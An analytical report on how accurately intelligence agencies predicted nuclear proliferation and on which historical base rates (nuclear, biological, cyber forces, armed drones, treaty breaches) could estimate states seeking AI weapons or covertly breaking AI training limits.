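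These base rates are much higher than the share of all capable states that seek a bomb in any ten-year period, because analysts repeatedly assessed the countries they already suspected. Eight countries account for about 60 per cent of the judgments, with West Germany and Japan assessed 20 times each. The 199 judgments are therefore far from independent, and part of the improvement in the 1960s came from analysts correcting a few wrong judgments and then repeating the corrected ones.

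### Why the predictions improved

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early mistakes. In October 1958 the board that approved the estimates reviewed that year's work, decided it lacked good information, and asked embassies, the military and the CIA for more. The economics counsellor at the embassy in Stockholm thought the estimates exaggerated Sweden's potential, although the army attaché mostly agreed with the analysts.

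After 1958, accuracy rose most for the countries marked as targets. In Miller's statistical model, it rose by 70 percentage points for those countries and by 14 points for the others, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

He also tested several rival explanations:

- **Political priority.** Presidents Kennedy and Johnson cared more about proliferation than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had already jumped by 1960, before Kennedy took office.
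- **Treaties.** The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere came in 1963 and the NPT in 1968, both after the improvement.
- **New staff.** Five of the 13 members of the board supervising the estimates left between 1957 and 1958. None of the other eight left between 1958 and 1960, when accuracy rose from 56 to 92 per cent.
- **Satellites.** The Corona spy satellites began flying in 1959, but among nuclear programmes they concentrated on China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea. The improvement came mainly in Europe and Japan. Photographs of a reactor also reveal little about what its owner wants.
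- **Vaguer language.** Analysts could have improved their record by making clear predictions only when they were sure. In fact they hedged slightly less in the 1960s.

Ruling out these rival explanations makes it more plausible that analysts learned, but doesn't prove it. They may have learned the base rate, which is that most countries able to build a bomb would not try. The share of their judgments predicting a weapons effort fell from 74 to 33 per cent, close to the true figure of 36. They must also have become better at telling countries apart, because 84 per cent of their remaining "yes" predictions were right. If they had only said "no" more often, without knowing any more about each country, about 36 per cent of those predictions would have been right.

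Their reasoning about West Germany supports this. In the 1960s they expected that doubts about American protection would make West German leaders consider acquiring a bomb, but that fear of the Soviet reaction and opposition at home would hold them back. Miller thinks they were mostly right for the right reasons, though they gave too much weight to treaty restrictions and were slow to recognise the importance of American opposition.

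The improvement lasted at least until 1974, when 89 per cent of the judgments in a similar estimate were correct. Pessimism had returned by 1982, when, according to Lavoy's *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), the tone of an estimate suggested that more countries would get the bomb and the only question was when. In 1985, the National Intelligence Council's *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* tried to explain why so little proliferation had apparently happened. It concluded that governments in developing countries had weaker reasons to seek a bomb than analysts had once thought.

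### Missed and underrated programmes

Even in Miller's data, false negatives outnumbered false positives by 13 to 8 in the 1960s. Alex Bollfrass compared American, British, East German and West German intelligence files from the Cold War. In a summary for the political science site Good Authority, he reports that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He also finds that well over 90 per cent of American and British estimates were correct.

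A score above 90 per cent may be less impressive than it sounds. By Singh and Way's dates, seven of about 150 countries were pursuing nuclear weapons in 1987, so an analyst who answered "no" for every country that year would have been right about 95 per cent of the time. But the continental European agencies got half their estimates wrong, which suggests the questions were not all easy.

Bollfrass counts mistakes about how far a programme had got as well as mistakes about whether a country wanted a weapon. An agency that knows a country is building a bomb but expects the first test three years later than it happens has underestimated the programme without misjudging the country's intent. His ten-to-one ratio is therefore weaker evidence about intent than Miller's figures, but it makes it hard to argue that agencies habitually exaggerate.

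American analysts underestimated South Africa's ability to build nuclear weapons. In 1966, Lavoy recounts, they correctly named it among the countries most likely to want them, but thought it would need substantial outside help. South Africa began a crash programme in 1973 and had built six bombs by 1989.

India is harder to classify, because a 1964 forecast can count as an overestimate or an underestimate depending on when India's weapons programme began. Analysts thought that year that India would more likely than not decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. The National Security Archive treats this as premature, because India took almost ten years to decide on a nuclear test. Lavoy writes that India had already been running a covert weapons programme for over a decade by 1966, which would mean that the analysts were late.

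Several agencies underestimated Israel's nuclear programme. In December 1964 the CIA thought Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons, but Israel had an operational one by May 1967. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* recounts that West German intelligence was still telling a minister in 1985 that it had found no proof of Israeli weapons. Some American mistakes are probably missing from the public record. By 2005 the CIA had released the 1960 and 1963 estimates only with the analysis of Israel removed, and it approved a further release of the 1963 document, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, as late as February 2026.

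Miller's earlier study found that analysts underestimated weapons programmes less often in countries with nuclear energy. Bollfrass found that analysts were more likely to mischaracterise programmes that produced energy, and that larger and more complex programmes were harder to assess. A civilian power programme may give agencies more reason to watch a country, while making it harder to work out what its weapons scientists have achieved. Bollfrass also found that stricter international inspections tended to go with better intelligence.

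### The opposite finding

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached nearly the opposite conclusion. An early version of their work, the conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It reports that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article about Montgomery's research, says that nine of the 16 were overestimated, including Iran, Libya and North Korea.

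Every state in that sample was thought to have sought a bomb, so it includes few if any states that did not want one. It can show that analysts exaggerated how close Libya was to a weapon, but not how often they wrongly suspected a country of seeking one. Such a sample would have excluded most of the false alarms of the 1950s, including those about Belgium and Canada.

That doesn't remove the conflict with Bollfrass, who also studied progress. Part of the explanation may be that Montgomery and Mount count states while Bollfrass counts individual estimates. If an agency underestimated a country in ten reports and greatly overestimated it in one, a researcher counting states would have to choose which error represents the case. Montgomery also goes back to wartime Germany, whereas Bollfrass's ratio begins in the 1960s.

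Later evidence has also weakened some claims that agencies exaggerated. In 2010 Montgomery doubted American warnings from the early 2000s that North Korea had a substantial programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The plant makes North Korea a weak example of exaggeration, though it doesn't prove that the warnings were accurate when analysts made them.

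Montgomery and Mount blame most of the errors on policy. In Koch's account, American warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations worsened and sanctions tightened. If analysts slant their conclusions to suit their government, a better starting probability won't solve the problem, because they can slant that too. Montgomery mainly recommends keeping intelligence work separate from policy.

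### How sure officials are

Friedman tested what national security officials believe before their views go through the several drafts and committees that usually precede a published estimate. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials, mostly military officers, at four defence colleges in North America and Europe. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and judged the chance that each one was true. The surveys produced more than 60,000 judgments.

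When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was .280, so typical participants would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

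Officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time, an error of 22 points, while those they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time, an error of 33 points. To check that his phrasing hadn't caused this, Friedman randomly assigned officials opposite versions of the questions. For example, some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others the chance of the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 per cent.

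If intelligence analysts share this tendency, being asked whether a state is seeking a weapon would raise their estimate of the probability by about five percentage points. Starting from even odds when only one state in ten is seeking a weapon would cause a much larger error in the same direction.

Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants did better, with an average score of .274 compared with .291 for the rest. Even they did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time.

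Friedman says that his results measure intuition, not finished intelligence work, which can look very different. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the unit was underconfident. Review by colleagues may remove overconfidence or make analysts too cautious, and Friedman's survey can't show which agencies avoid both problems.

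### When the base rate would have helped

The predictions of 1957–58 are the clearest case in which using a base rate would have helped. The analysts' evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it should have raised a starting estimate of 42 per cent only to about 44 per cent. Starting from even odds would have given 52 per cent, which is too high but far from certain. Most of the overestimate therefore came from treating a country's ability as evidence of its intent, and only a little came from the starting point. Quoting the base rate would have protected the analysts from both mistakes.

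Politicians can also inflate a forecast after analysts have separated ability from intent. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons capabilities by the 1970s. Lavoy traces the warning to a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which lists 19 countries and rates their motivation separately from their ability. Canada, for example, was one or two years from being able to test a bomb, but had "very low" motivation. Only five countries had a motivation rating of moderate or higher: China, Egypt, France, Israel and West Germany. Three of those five had the bomb by 1967, so the motivation ratings were a much better guide to proliferation than the number of countries listed.

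The American assessment of Iraq in 2002, the best-known overestimate, fits the pattern less well. An article published by the CIA calls it "failed", and Bollfrass describes it as a major exception to the usual underestimates. Iraq had already run a secret nuclear programme and hidden weapons work from inspectors. Any reasonable reference class for such a state would have given a fairly high starting probability, so a base rate would not have corrected the error. Analysts needed better evidence and more doubt about the evidence they had.

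A low base rate would have made the CIA's assessment of Israel worse, because it would have given the agency another reason to believe in 1964 that Israel had decided against the bomb. Starting from a lower rate reduces false positives, but unless the evidence also improves, it causes an agency to miss more real programmes.

The good results of the 1960s also depended on a high base rate, since 36 per cent of the cases involved countries that did seek a bomb. When analysts predicted that a country would seek one, they were right 84 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of the cases had involved such countries, equally skilled analysts would have been right about a third of the time.

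## Which states have frontier AI capacity, and what would count as seeking a weapon?

Only the United States and China have firms that train AI models at or near the frontier. A little over 30 states host AI data centres, and nearly every state can run a model released by others. Any of these groups could be the reference class for a base rate about AI. Deciding what counts as seeking a weapon is harder, because most military use of AI is legal.

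### Three tests of capability

A developer builds an advanced model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called its weights. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, puts the United States and China far ahead of every other country in AI development. The writer Dror Poleg calculates from Epoch's records that these two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing used for recent frontier models.

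A stricter test would leave only the United States, whose firms make the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, meaning the best whose weights anyone can download, came from the Chinese firm Z.ai. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Since weapons programmes usually last for years, a lag of a few months is a poor reason to exclude China.

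A second test is whether a state has large clusters, groups of chips that work together as one computer. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. According to a Taiwanese news story by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the American share was 78 per cent for the first half of 2026, and China has about 18 per cent of the chips, though many of them are less powerful.

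Other countries are much further behind. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. They know of no major cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

Even China passes this test only if the threshold is fairly low. It has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

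Smuggling makes China's total AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures. A later Epoch study estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of that total. China counts as capable with or without the smuggled chips, but a smaller state could conceivably cross a threshold with chips that no public dataset records.

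More states may soon have large clusters. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned sites includes projects of at least one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, in France, India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention another in Australia. If all six countries build them, eight states will have clusters of that size or close to it, though Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* warns that such plans often change.

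States in the third group can only run or adapt models built elsewhere. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the American think tank CNAS, says that most governments with a national model project start from an open-weight model and train it further on local languages and data. Many others build smaller models from scratch. CNAS counts 21 such projects as of June 2026. Running a downloaded model takes far less equipment than training one, and people in nearly 150 countries already use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026).

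Some states fall between these groups. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) covers models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. At least 14 states have produced one, including Finland, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. But such a model can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, so producing one is about as weak a test of frontier AI capacity as owning a research reactor is of nuclear weapons capacity. Our World in Data assigns models to countries by where their developers are based, and one model can count for several countries.

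| Test of capability | States that pass |
|---|---|
| Firms train models at or near the frontier | 2 |
| Has some of the world's largest AI clusters | At least 2, or about 8 if announced projects go ahead |
| Has produced a model that took over 10²³ operations to train | At least 14 |
| Hosts any AI data centre | A little over 30 |
| Can run or adapt an open-weight model | Nearly all |

The number of capable states therefore ranges from two to nearly 200, a wider range than the 30 to 69 for nuclear weapons. The right test of capability depends on the weapon. An open-weight model may be enough for a government that wants software to steer a cheap drone, but building the strongest possible system for cyberattacks requires frontier capacity.

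### Private owners

According to Epoch AI, private companies held 80 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 per cent at the end of 2025. This weakens the link between a state's AI capacity and its intent. Governments usually decide whether their country gets an enrichment plant, but most AI clusters exist because a company expected to find customers.

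It can be hard to say which state has frontier AI capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location doesn't settle who owns it or who can use it through the cloud. For example, G42, an Emirati company, will build the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, and American firms will help operate it, so a researcher could reasonably count it for either the UAE or the United States.

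Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, record which parts of the AI supply chain each country's companies are involved in and which parts take place on its territory. The choice between these measures can greatly change a country's score. Switzerland scores nine on the first and one on the second, while Vietnam scores one and four. Liu and Turobov add that neither measure shows that the government controls the activity.

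A government can still restrict what a private company does. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, which led other countries to worry that Washington had a "kill switch". Building data centres at home protects them only partly. CNAS doubts that any national computing project outside China will be wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

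Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers who mapped the world's AI data centres, compares the states that have them to oil producers, which have long had outsized influence on world affairs (a comparison repeated in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*). As with oil, a government could want data centres for the influence they bring, without wanting a weapon.

### What would count as seeking

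The broadest definition would count any military use of AI. Armed forces use it to sort surveillance images, plan maintenance and guide drones. International law allows these uses as long as any attacks obey the laws of war, which forbid targeting civilians and using weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. The United States and China both use AI in these ways, so this definition would count every state with frontier capacity as a seeker and do little to help an analyst tell them apart.

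A narrower definition would count only uses of AI that many states want to ban, especially weapons that select and attack people without human control. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty against such weapons by 2026. The General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold more talks, but its resolutions don't bind states, and no treaty banning these weapons is in force. A state can therefore build and keep such a weapon today without breaking a specific ban, though using it may break the laws of war.

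Researchers would also have to decide when a state starts seeking such a weapon. Some warships have had guns that fire automatically since about 1980, but these are meant to hit incoming missiles, not people. A drone might need an operator's approval for each attack until a software update removes that step. The state could count as a seeker from the day it orders the drone, or from when it writes or activates the update. These dates could be years apart, and outsiders might see only the order.

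Using AI to make biological weapons is simpler to classify, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons. It covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a member that used an AI model to design a pathogen as a weapon would break the treaty just as it would with older methods. Researchers should count this as seeking biological weapons, since a separate AI category would count the same programme twice. The Chemical Weapons Convention also applies whether or not a state uses AI.

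Seeking could also mean training a model beyond a limit set by international agreement, but no such limit exists. The nearest thing is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the threshold in Our World in Data's count. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, more than 30 models exceed the Act's threshold. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't forbid them from training larger models. It exempts AI used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defence.

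States cannot intend to break a limit before it exists, so the rate of violations is undefined until then. Reporting the rate as zero would suggest that states had faced a rule and kept it. If states agree on a limit, researchers should count each state's violations only from the time the limit binds that state, as with Libya and the NPT.

A limit on training would also need regular revision. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because of better-chosen training data. As methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models while staying under a fixed limit. A count of violations could then fall even if more states had dangerous systems.

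### Telling military from civilian AI

Any ban would require outsiders to tell forbidden work from permitted work. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine why this is harder for some technologies than others. They start with distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version into a weapon.

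Vaynman and Volpe also consider integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspecting a widely used technology can expose many unrelated military and commercial secrets, so governments are more likely to refuse inspections. Vaynman and Volpe rate 24 technologies on both measures, which gives 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
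|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970 | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Nuclear technology is also hard to classify as civilian or military, but inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's armed forces, so most governments accept inspections.

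Two Cold War cases show how the measures work. In 1964 the Americans and Soviets failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because missiles and civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and American intelligence could tell them apart from space rockets without inspections. The two countries then agreed to limit the missiles.

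Satellites became harder to classify over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without a ban.

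Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because they think military systems will probably look the same as civilian ones, with any differences hidden in the code, and that both armies and economies will use AI for a great many tasks. They suggest that states try to restrict harmful actions instead of the technology, though this means responding only after the damage is done. They are forecasting here, since AI is not one of their 29 cases, which include only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not technologies that merely support them.

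The forecast fits drone software better than it fits frontier training. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, and Stanford HAI reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Outside researchers could estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, so a limit on cluster size might be checkable. A limit on how clusters are used would be much harder to check, because the same cluster can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors would need to see the work itself, and the companies that own most of the clusters would have trade secrets to protect.

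## What base rate could be used for states with frontier AI?

The best base rate for a state with frontier AI depends on which behaviour is being estimated. Military use of AI doesn't need one, because the United States and China already use AI in their armed forces. The record of arms treaties suggests that the probability of a state secretly breaking an agreed limit on AI training is about 5 per cent for an average treaty member and 20 to 40 per cent for a great power, though the great-power range is based on only five countries. No dataset covers AI itself, so all such figures come from other technologies.

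A borrowed rate is useful only if states had similar reasons to want the other technology and similar ways of getting it.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological programmes

Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium in that it takes a large, expensive facility that few states have. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the states with an enrichment or reprocessing plant have had a nuclear weapons programme, depending on the list of programmes used. But many of them built the plant because they wanted a bomb, whereas most large AI clusters are commercial. States that built all their nuclear plants openly are a closer match for states with frontier AI, and roughly one in ten of them went on to have a weapons programme. There are only ten such states, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 40 per cent.

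The rate for states with a research reactor, 25 to 30 per cent, averages two very different groups: states with an ENR plant, which had every recorded programme, and states without one, which had none. An average over all states that have trained a fairly large AI model would have the same defect, because it would give Finland the same rate as the United States.

On Poor Toulabi's stricter lists, 11 per cent of all countries have sought chemical weapons and 6 per cent have sought biological weapons. These weapons resemble AI in that ordinary industry supplies most of what a programme needs, and no single type of building reveals that a programme exists. But Cross and Carus think states mostly avoided biological weapons because they had little military use. If they are right, the biological weapons rate could badly underestimate how many states will seek military AI, which armed forces already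 find useful.

### Cyber forces and armed drones

Cyber forces and armed drones are closer to AI in other ways. Both are legal, depend on technology that civilians use every day, and have spread mostly in the past 20 years.

A cyber force here means an active-duty military organisation with authority over operations in computer networks, whether to defend them, collect information or attack. Civilian intelligence agencies, reservists and emergency response teams don't count. In 2000 seven states had one: China, Greece, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Thailand and the United States. Ten states had one in 2007, and 61 did by 2018, or 35 per cent of the 172 UN members with active armed forces. Between 2007 and 2018, a state without a cyber force had about a 3.4 per cent chance of creating one each year, about 17 times the average rate at which states started nuclear weapons programmes.

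Creating a cyber force is weaker evidence of intent than starting a nuclear weapons programme. Breaking into a foreign network can help a state defend its own systems or prepare an attack. Governments may also want to display their cyber units to deter enemies, as an article for the Council on Foreign Relations points out, while they usually hide nuclear weapons programmes. Fewer states are known to carry out attacks. A Geneva policy brief, described in Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security*, counts at least 40 by 2019, four times as many as in 2011. Forty is about 21 per cent of UN members.

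Most researchers find that alliances make states less likely to seek nuclear weapons, but alliances seem to have made states more likely to create cyber forces. Nearly 80 per cent of NATO's members had a cyber force by 2018, compared with about a quarter of other states with armed forces. Analysts have good reason to lower their estimate of the chance that a state wants a nuclear weapon if it has a powerful ally, but making the same adjustment for military AI could move the estimate in the wrong direction.

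Armed drones spread even more unevenly, because much depended on who was willing to sell them. The University of Pennsylvania's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* counts three states with armed drones before 2011 (Britain, Israel and the United States) and 18 more that obtained them by 2019. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) counts at least 20. According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), nine of the 11 states that first acquired them between 2013 and 2018 got them from China. Another 11 states acquired them in the next three years, six of them from Turkey.

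The natural denominator for turning these counts into rates is the number of states with any military drones. Pickrell (2019) reports that about 60 countries had them in 2010 and 95 in 2019.

| Year | States with armed drones | States with any military drones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | About 60 | 5% |
| 2019 | 21 | 95 | 22% |
| 2023 | About 43 | More than 100 | Roughly 40% |

The last row is the least certain. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) shows that China, Turkey and the United States have sold armed drones to 40 countries since 2018. Adding the three sellers makes 43, but some deliveries may be incomplete, and the sources may define armed drones differently. The figure for all drone owners comes from E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment*, which also reports that about 40 of them are trying to arm their drones.

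An analyst in 2010 who took 5 per cent as the rate for armed drones over the coming decade would have been badly wrong. States may already have wanted armed drones, but few could buy them until China began exporting them widely. AI weapons could spread in a similar way if one country starts selling them cheaply, or if a developer releases a model that makes them easy to build.

The traits of drone owners also differ from those of states that sought nuclear weapons. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that a state's technological capacity strongly predicts whether it gets the most advanced drones. States can buy simpler drones without being able to make them. *Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 depended on the type of government as well as on threats such as terrorism.

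### Which rate fits which question

Seeking an AI weapon could mean any military use of AI, building a weapon that is banned or that many states want to ban, or breaking an agreed limit on training AI. Each meaning needs a different comparison. The second needs two, because biological weapons are already illegal and autonomous weapons are not.

| What the state might be doing | Closest comparison | Starting rate |
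|---|---|---|
| Using AI in its armed forces | Military cyber forces | 35% of states with armed forces in 2018 |
| Building weapons that attack people without human control | Armed drones | 22% of drone owners in 2019, roughly 40% in 2023 |
| Using AI to make biological weapons | Biological weapons programmes | 6% of all countries |
| Breaking an agreed limit on training | Breaches of the NPT | 5% of members, or 35% of those with an enrichment or reprocessing plant |

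The cyber figure is useful mainly for states whose armed forces keep quiet about AI. It is probably too low by now, since the count ends in 2018 and was rising by four or five states a year.

The rate for armed drones is a good base rate for autonomous weapons because some autonomous weapons are armed drones with different software. A government that already owns the aircraft may need only a software update to remove the human operator from the decision to attack. However, removing the operator may make commanders more uneasy than arming a drone did, since they would still have to answer for the software's mistakes. The drone rate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least until a few armies have used autonomous weapons successfully.

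The biological rate needs the least adjustment, because a state that uses AI to design a pathogen as a weapon has a biological weapons programme by the usual definition. AI could still change the rate over time. If it makes biological weapons easier to develop, more states will be capable of developing them, but the share of capable states that try will rise only if the others had held back because they lacked the ability.

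If only a few states could break a limit on AI training, the 35 per cent rate is the better match, because NPT members that could not make bomb material had much less opportunity to cheat. But that rate covers decades of membership. Capable members started new programmes at a rate of about 0.7 per cent a year, so the chance that a capable state would break a ten-year agreement is about 7 per cent.

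### When the capable states are great powers

Averages over dozens of countries may be a poor guide to the United States and China. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all built nuclear weapons, and all five had a cyber force by 2018. Every nuclear power in Horowitz and Narang's data already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb. A great power that did not pursue a major new military technology would break a long pattern.

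The perfect nuclear record is partly circular, because the bomb is one reason people still call Britain and France great powers. Using the great powers of 1939, before any nuclear weapons programme had got far, avoids this problem. Historians usually count seven: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. Six of them, or 86 per cent, are on Jo and Gartzke's list of programmes, with a confidence interval from 49 to 97 per cent. The exception is Italy, which Levite's looser list includes among the states that tried and gave up.

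Even that interval is too narrow, because these governments were reacting to one another. Fear of a German bomb helped start the American project, and the American bomb led Stalin to speed up the Soviet project. The United States and China watch each other's AI programmes just as closely. If one of them decides to seek a particular AI weapon, the other becomes much more likely to do the same, so the two decisions are not independent.

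With only two states at the frontier, the share that seek a weapon can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A formula can still produce an estimate. Laplace's rule of succession treats every possible underlying rate as equally likely before counting any cases. If s of n earlier cases had some property, it puts the chance that the next case will have it at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the five current great powers and nuclear weapons, the rule gives 6/7, or 86 per cent. AI has no past cases to count, so s and n are both zero and the rule gives 50 per cent, which is the probability it assumes before any cases are counted.

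Great powers have a more mixed record when they have promised not to build a weapon. All five have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale, and American officials have raised concerns about China. The violation rate is 20 per cent, or 40 per cent if China is counted, far above the 1 to 3 per cent for all members. Five countries are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since the interval for one out of five runs from 4 to 62 per cent. Of the five, only Russia is among the disputed cases under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

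The nuclear record therefore fits an AI race without agreed limits, where a great power can go ahead without breaking a promise. Once states agree on a limit, the treaty record fits better. The NPT is an imperfect guide to how the great powers would behave, because it lets all five keep their nuclear weapons. A deal between the United States and China would look more like the US-Soviet missile treaties, which restricted the two strongest powers. Those treaties have a mixed record too. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and in 2019 the United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of violating it.

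### How much the starting figure matters

Suppose an intelligence agency finds a large, unexplained purchase of AI chips by a state that has agreed to a limit on training. The agency judges that such a purchase is five times as likely if the state is secretly breaking the limit as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 5). The table applies Bayes' rule to three starting probabilities. It also shows the results for evidence that the state is complying, with a ratio of 1/5, and for much stronger evidence of cheating, with a ratio of 20.

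| Starting probability | Where it could come from | Ratio of 1/5 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All NPT members that broke their promise | 1% | 21% | 51% |
| 25% | Reactor states with a nuclear weapons programme | 6% | 63% | 87% |
| 70% | ENR states with a nuclear weapons programme, on Jo and Gartzke's list (68%, rounded up) | 32% | 92% | 98% |

Two analysts who agree on how strong the evidence from the purchase is could still reach 21 and 92 per cent, because they started from 5 and 70 per cent. If their government would act only above 90 per cent, an analyst starting from 70 per cent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of just under 4. An analyst starting from 25 per cent would need a ratio of 27, and one starting from 5 per cent would need 171. Few pieces of intelligence are as strong as that last figure requires, so only something like an inspector's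 discovery of the hidden cluster would be enough for the analyst who started from 5 per cent.

All three starting figures are shares of states that did something at any time over several decades, so they are too high as estimates of the chance that a project is running now. The 70 per cent figure is especially unsuitable, because no ENR state is known to have started a nuclear weapons programme since 1985. It is best treated as an upper bound for someone who thinks a great power would behave in an AI race as the great powers did after 1945.

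### Estimates of covert AI projects

Recent work on verifying AI agreements mostly examines whether inspectors would catch a state that cheats, and takes the wish to cheat for granted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on evading inspection, because the benefits of cheating may appear very large. That assumption is sensible for designing inspections, but it is not an estimate of how many states would try to cheat.

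The nearest thing to a published estimate of this rate is an estimate of how much computing power a cheating state could hide. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an international deal that slows the development of AI. A passage quoted in the discussion under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert chips amounting to between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The group gives this range an 80 per cent chance of containing the right answer, assuming that both governments act competently. The middle estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

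These figures are conditional on China deciding to cheat, so they can't be used as the probability that it will. The group also says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also relies heavily on judgement, ranking 28 ways of checking compliance by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits.

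*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has located the data centres that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Hiding 1.5 million H100s would take 150 sites of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other kinds of enforcement, as better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

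Missing chips would be evidence of cheating only if states that cheat had more of them than states that don't. Many missing chips may belong to small companies that nobody has surveyed.

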